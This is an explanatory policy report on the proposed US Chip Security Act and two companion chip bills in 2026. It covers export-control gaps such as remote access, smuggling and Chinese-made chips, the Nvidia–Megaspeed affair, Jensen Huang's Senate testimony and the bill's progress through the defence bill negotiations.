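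Even if everyone obeyed the rule, Chinese companies could still get some remote access by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. This works poorly for training a large model but reasonably well for running a finished one, since separate sites can serve different users.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from China. BIS's rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and the House version of the Chip Security Act does not require checks on chips inside the United States.

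The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat. But ByteDance could use the same chips to train a language model at night, and neither a ping nor an inventory would reveal the change. Workload verification might reveal it, if it worked. Cotton's text would make Commerce study workload verification, but Huizenga left that study out when he proposed the House version as an amendment to the defence bill in 2025.

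Enforcement is weaker for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which gives operators less reason to comply if they already have all the chips they need than if they plan to buy more from Nvidia. Operators may also challenge some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

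It is unclear how committed BIS is to the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The administration could also withdraw the rule without asking Congress.

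### Chips China already has or can buy

The licensed route is small now but could grow quickly. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its last reported quarter, according to Faisal. If Nvidia and AMD shipped all of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May 2026, licensed sales could rival remote access. The Chip Security Act would help BIS keep track of those chips but give it no new reason to refuse a licence.

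The bill would also do little about chips that left the United States before its rules took effect. Under the House timetable, exporters could keep shipping chips without a security mechanism until December 2027. An older chip would need one if its owner later sent it to another country or passed it to a new user, but a smuggler would ignore that requirement too. Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, which may cover some older chips sooner.

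There is no public count of the covered chips already outside the United States. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, customers had contracts for more than 2.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2026, up from less than 0.4 at the end of 2023, according to research cited by Caijing. Not all of that capacity has been built, and not all of it is meant for AI, but the growth suggests that the region already has many untracked chips.

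The Act would not require chips already in China to respond to location checks. Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there, enough to power and cool roughly a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. These prices support the view that smuggling continued into 2026, but the trade data do not identify the chips inside the servers.

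### Chips made in China

Huawei is likely to supply more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia only about 8%, according to a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Huxiu cites. Developers have long preferred Nvidia partly because so much AI software depends on CUDA, its programming platform, but the software for Huawei's chips is improving. On 30 September DeepSeek released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips that match the ones it had already released for Nvidia's.

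These figures make China look more self-sufficient than it is. Market share does not measure unmet demand, and Bernstein's forecast presumably leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huxiu argues that deliveries of Chinese chips still lag behind demand, and that it takes time to get ten thousand of them working together reliably. Tencent would have little reason to pay Oracle $7 billion if it could get enough good chips at home.

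Chinese companies can also design chips and have them made abroad. Foreign factories already must presume that certain advanced chips fall under US controls unless they can show otherwise. BIS's November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence, including China. A location check would not help with Chinese-designed chips, because they would not carry Nvidia's or AMD's keys.

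### Which gap matters most?

Remote access looks like the most important gap in 2026, because Chinese companies could legally rent the newest chips in large numbers. The November rule could shrink this gap considerably. But some Chinese companies that lose access to rented chips may turn to smugglers, which would make the Chip Security Act more useful than when renting was easy.

Nvidia would probably rank Chinese-made chips first, since it has played down smuggling by comparison. Epoch AI's estimates and the size of the rental deals suggest otherwise for now, but Nvidia may prove right if Huawei's production keeps growing. Location checks and sales bans would then matter less, and controls on chipmaking equipment would matter more.

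### What would the other two bills add?

Congressional leaders plan to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Warren supports both of the other bills. Jim Banks introduced one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on 30 April, with Warren and Cotton among its first cosponsors, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It was in the Senate's defence bill by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

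The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a separate licence for each sale of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. For 18 months, Commerce could not license the most advanced chips, such as Blackwell. For other advanced chips, including the H200, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Faisal reports that the bill also has language on remote access, backed by Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. If so, the administration could no longer abandon those restrictions on its own.

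The sales ban and the location checks might overlap for only six months. If Trump signed both into law on 20 December 2026 and the ban started that day, the ban would end in June 2028. Under the House text, Commerce would not have to require the checks until December 2027. Congress could extend the ban, but it would have little tracking data to help it decide.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would change export law to treat remote access to a chip like the export of one. According to Caijing, the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it went to the Senate. BIS's November rule mostly controls the supply of chips to data centres. The bill would give BIS clearer authority over renting remote access to them.

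The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of machines that make chips, including those from Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML get American permission. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected sales this year.

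Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). This is overstated, since Huawei already sells Chinese-made chips in large numbers. The MATCH Act would more likely slow the growth of Chinese production. Its restrictions on servicing could matter most, because factories in China already have many of the machines.

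| Source of computing power | Chip Security Act | AI OVERWATCH Act | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled after export | Could reveal missing chips | Makes more sales to China illegal, but does not track chips | No effect |
| Chips rented abroad | Confirms where they are | Reportedly restricts access | No effect |
| Licensed sales to China | Tracks the chips | Bans some sales and lets Congress block others | No effect |
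| Chips already in China | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | No effect |
| Chips made in China | No effect | No effect | Limits the equipment to make them |

### What happens after a failed check?

If 2,000 chips in Malaysia stopped responding, the operator would first look for a fault. If it found none and Commerce had made reporting compulsory, the operator or the exporter would tell BIS. BIS agents could then compare purchase records and ask an export control officer abroad to visit the site. American officers have no police powers in Malaysia, so they would need the company or the Malaysian authorities to cooperate.

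BIS has few people for this work. In the mid-2020s it had roughly 500 to 600 employees, who also handled licences and wrote rules, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One officer in Singapore covered most of South-East Asia. These numbers may have changed since. Flynn told Warren's committee that the $215 million increase proposed for 2027 is a 90% rise, which would put the current budget at about $240 million.

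The November rule will add to the workload at BIS, which now has to review licences for five more countries and for data centres anywhere in the world that have Chinese customers. Location checks could save officers some unnecessary visits, but they would also produce new cases to investigate.

A bill from Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, would increase the number of export control officers abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 41 votes to 3 on 22 April 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill is not one of the three chip bills that leaders agreed to add to the defence bill, although the Chip Security Act would probably work much better with it.

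#### Punishing a foreign buyer

If BIS proved that the Malaysian company had sent its chips to China, it could fine the company up to twice the chips' value. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the company had no money or property in the United States. Prosecutors could charge the company's managers, but would need to arrest them or have them extradited. One of the three Super Micro defendants was still a fugitive when the charges became public.

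BIS can more easily cut off a foreign company's future supplies by adding it to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. This is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but a minor one to a shell company that its owners set up for a single order and can replace cheaply.

Listed companies can also have affiliates that are not on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule automatically extending the restrictions to certain affiliates, but suspended it in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS has to list an affiliate separately or find another reason to stop a sale to it.

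The US can also pressure governments. Under the November rule, BIS will consider import restrictions or tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia would have more to lose from that than a shell company would from a fine, but the penalty would also hurt Malaysian companies that had followed the rules.

Congress may make cases easier to bring. On the day it approved the officers bill, the committee also passed two other bills, each by 44 to 0. One would raise civil penalties, and the other would give the government ten years to act on a violation, instead of the usual five. The extra time could help with investigations of smuggling through shell companies, which may take years to untangle. But neither bill would recover a chip from China, and no version of the Chip Security Act requires Commerce to make a stolen chip stop working.

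## How far has the bill got in Congress?

As of 4 December 2026, neither chamber of Congress had passed the Chip Security Act. Congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to put it in the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which was by far its best chance of becoming law soon. But they had not released the text of that bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

### The first attempt, in 2025

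A bill goes to the president only after both chambers pass identical text, so supporters often introduce the same proposal in both. Huizenga introduced the House version on 15 May 2025, a week after Cotton introduced the Senate version. His bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which did not vote on it for ten months.

Huizenga tried a faster route by proposing an amendment to the House's defence bill in August 2025. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal points out, so members try to attach other proposals to it. An attached measure does not need its own floor vote, and in the final vote members can oppose it only by opposing the whole defence bill. Huizenga's amendment did not make it into the final law, and the House website still labels it a discussion draft.

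The GAIN AI Act, a different chip measure that Banks and Warren supported, got further that year. It would have made companies like Nvidia offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in October 2025. The House did not, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December.

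Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied for its removal. When Jensen Huang testified to the Senate a year later, Banks claimed, according to Faisal, that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. He then asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?", which suggests that Huang had since voiced some support. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

The Senate passed the final defence bill on 17 December 2025 (Office of Senator Tim Scott, *Sen. Tim Scott Secures Defense Wins for South Carolina in NDAA*, 2025), and Trump signed it the next day. Trump had announced the H200 decision earlier that month. If the GAIN AI Act had survived, Nvidia would have had to offer those H200s to American customers first.

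The Senate approved the GAIN AI Act as part of a larger bill, but the act still failed. Breaking Defense's *House GOP defectors tank procedural vote to bring NDAA to floor* (2026) describes how leaders of the two Armed Services committees usually merge the House and Senate defence bills and can remove provisions before the final votes. The Chip Security Act faces the same risk in 2026.

### The committee vote in March 2026

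The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The case had given the bill "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

The committee voted 42 to 0, according to a copy of the official action record for the *Chip Security Act*. The record describes the vote as "by the Yeas and Nays", meaning a clerk recorded how each member voted. *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. Bloomberg Law instead reported a voice vote, in which members call out their answers together and nobody counts them. Both may have happened, because a committee often takes a voice vote first and, if a member asks for a recorded vote, holds it later in the day.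 Bloomberg Law published its article that afternoon and may have described only the voice vote.

The unanimous vote shows that few members wanted to oppose action on chip smuggling, but they could have wanted different measures. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, praised the bill for "implementing location verification". Huizenga described it as "scaling up best security practices" and said it had benefited from industry feedback. The text allowed both readings because Commerce could require location checks or accept audits and company attestations.

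Committee approval allows the full House to take up a bill, but the majority party's leaders decide whether it gets a vote. They do not appear to have given the Chip Security Act a separate vote, and the Senate Banking Committee does not appear to have voted on Cotton's version either. If the Act becomes law through the defence bill, it will probably do so without a separate vote in either chamber.

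### Was the Act in the House or Senate defence bill?

The House's defence bill for 2027 probably did not contain the Act. Huizenga proposed adding it through an amendment dated 28 June 2026. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor, and it did not choose this one.

The amendments on the House Rules Committee's list are numbered as high as 1,342, and the committee allowed 320, fewer than one in four. The only allowed amendment under Huizenga's name would make it easier to share missile-related technology with Australia and Britain. The committee's choice is weak evidence of opposition to the chip bill, since the committee also rejected other bipartisan proposals. One of them, according to Picon (2026) in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*, would have created an energy security bureau at the State Department.

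The House had trouble passing the defence bill, for reasons unrelated to chips. Its first attempt to begin debate failed on 30 June by 198 votes to 224, when some Republicans voted against their leaders. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Republican leaders had arranged to attach the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an elections bill that most Democrats oppose. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, had called the plan a "shell game" and predicted it would fail even if the House passed the combined bill, according to Breaking Defense.

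The Senate's version stalled even earlier. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin considering it, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

The same report said that the manager's amendment would include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The senators in charge of a bill put together this package of changes, usually after clearing it with senior members of both parties. Inclusion was therefore a good sign for the three chip bills, and Banks and Warren had led the push for it. But the amendment was still only a proposal, and the Senate had not begun to debate the bill it would change. News reports that summer that chip measures were in the Senate's defence bill probably referred to this amendment.

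By mid-October the Senate had apparently still not passed its own bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. Even if the Senate doesn't pass its bill, leaders can negotiate a final text and put it to both chambers. In November Rehman described the Chip Security Act as part of those negotiations.

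China objected as soon as the plan became public. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that Beijing rejected adding "negative content about China" to the defence bill and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The statement, quoted in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026), was about all three chip bills. The supply-chain warning applies more to the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking equipment than to location checks, which would not stop lawful shipments of chips that had them.

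### The Nvidia affair

The bill therefore already had wide support when Nvidia's troubles became public in November 2026. *The New York Times* reported that Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, might have links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with her. This was a national security matter because US investigators suspected Megaspeed of sending restricted chips to China.

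Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The same day, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List.

Huang says he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information and that he does not believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, and Beijing calls the espionage allegations baseless. Nobody has shown publicly that the relationship helped Megaspeed obtain chips.

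Some of the accusations also concern Trump. Huang confirmed that Nvidia had donated $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. The donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. Trump also owns millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock, which the White House says outside institutions manage independently. Warren called the affair "a huge corruption scandal". The timing gives Congress a reason to investigate but does not show that the donation influenced the H200 decision.

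### What did Huang tell the Senate?

The Senate Banking Committee listed Huang as the only witness for its 3 December hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. Two days earlier, House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

Huang's main admission was that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He did not name a destination, but Mollman reported that he had acknowledged the computers were going to China, which was the main subject of the hearing. Huang said that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so.

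That statement is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of its customers were smugglers. For the same reason, it would not help investigators work out how many chips had gone missing.

Warren accused Huang of lying when he previously denied there was any evidence of diversion. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He also testified that he first learned in 2025 that it might be. Both statements could be true, depending on when in 2025 he learned this and what he said afterwards.

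She also asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use in its export licence applications. Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. This argument does not rule out military use, because an army could use American chips without depending on them.

Huang blamed the smuggling partly on a "very complicated" supply chain between Nvidia and the final owners of its chips. He probably meant this as a defence, but it also supports the case for the Act. If Nvidia loses track of its chips after the first sale, tracking the chips themselves will reveal more than checking the first buyer.

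The administration may face more questions after the votes on the defence bill. Faisal's outlet, Paktechstan, reported on 4 December that the Senate had voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he missed a 17 December hearing on Nvidia chips in China. Lutnick's department would have to write and enforce the tracking rules.

### Why did Tim Scott's approval matter?

Scott endorsed the chip measures on the day of the hearing. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, reported that he had "for the first time signaled his support" for them. Faisal writes that shortly before the hearing began, Scott approved adding the three bills to the defence bill, and that his was the last approval needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

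Scott had this influence because his committee handles export controls. When negotiators want to add a measure that belongs to another committee to the defence bill, they normally ask that committee's chair and ranking member first. Neither has a legal veto, but by custom an objection from either can be enough to keep the measure out. Warren's support as ranking member therefore probably mattered more in these negotiations than her cosponsorship.

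Scott did not mention the bills in his opening statement, which Hendrix published in full. But he called for action on both smuggling and remote access, and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

The Nvidia affair may have helped to persuade him, though he could have reached the same decision without it. Most of the other support came earlier. The House committee had voted 42 to 0 in March, all 21 Senate cosponsors had joined by late June, and the three bills were in the planned Senate package by July. The affair probably did more to weaken Nvidia's lobbying than to win new supporters. Nvidia could ask Congress to trust its view of the GAIN AI Act in 2025, but by December 2026 its chief executive was answering accusations that he had lied about smuggling.

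### What still has to happen?

Four steps remained on 4 December:

1. **Leaders release the final text.** Faisal, citing Bloomberg, expected this within days. Until then they can still change the Act or drop it, as they dropped the GAIN AI Act at about the same point in 2025.
2. **The House votes.** A simple majority is enough under the usual procedure. If leaders use a faster one that limits debate and bars amendments, they need two-thirds.
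3. **The Senate votes.** The bill needs a simple majority to pass, but 60 votes to end debate if any senator insists on continuing it. Republicans therefore need some Democratic votes.
4. **The president acts.** Trump can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without his signature.

The final text will probably be closer to Huizenga's version than to Cotton's. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and inventory monitoring would not meet Cotton's requirement that the chip carry something to establish its location. But this is only a brief description in a news article, and a small change in the wording could decide how much Commerce has to do.

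The chip measures could also fail because of something else in the defence bill. For example, if Republican leaders kept the elections bill in the final text, Senate Democrats might block the whole package, including provisions that Warren and Schumer support.

There is enough time if the leaders keep to their schedule. In 2025 they released the final text on 7 December and Trump signed it on 18 December. The same pace would produce a law shortly before Christmas, which would be later than usual. According to the Congressional Research Service, defence bills since the 1977 fiscal year have become law in mid-November on average, 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October.

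### Would Trump sign it?

Trump would probably sign a defence bill that contained the Act, although he does not appear to have said so. As of July, the administration had not publicly stated its views on any of the three chip bills, according to the news report from the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

The other two are more likely to cause a dispute, since they would restrict sales and limit the president's control over licences. In January 2026 David Sacks shared a post on X claiming that the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the US against China, and added, "Correct." The post also alleged that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chair, sponsored the bill, and 15 other Republicans had cosponsored it. He replied that Sacks could advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise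 the opposite", according to Roll Call.

The Chip Security Act gives Trump less to object to than the AI OVERWATCH Act, because it leaves licensing decisions with his administration, gives the Commerce Department wide discretion and resembles an idea in his own AI Action Plan. But he cannot veto one part of the defence bill and sign the rest, so his view of the AI OVERWATCH Act could decide what happens to all three.

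In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021 with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The final defence bill in December 2025 also passed with more than two-thirds, by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate. A similar vote in 2026 would suggest that Congress could override a veto, but some Republicans who vote for the bill might not vote to override Trump.

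If the leaders fall behind, Trump could find it easier to block the bill. A president has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill reached Trump on 18 December, he could wait until 30 December to veto it, leaving Congress four days to respond. If it reached him after 22 December, the ten days would run past the end of this Congress, and he might be able to stop the bill by not signing it.

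If the Chip Security Act does not become law before this Congress ends, it will expire, and Cotton and Huizenga would have to reintroduce it, collect new cosponsors and return to the same committees. Commerce could still require location checks under its existing powers, as Cotton and Huizenga asked Lutnick to do in March.
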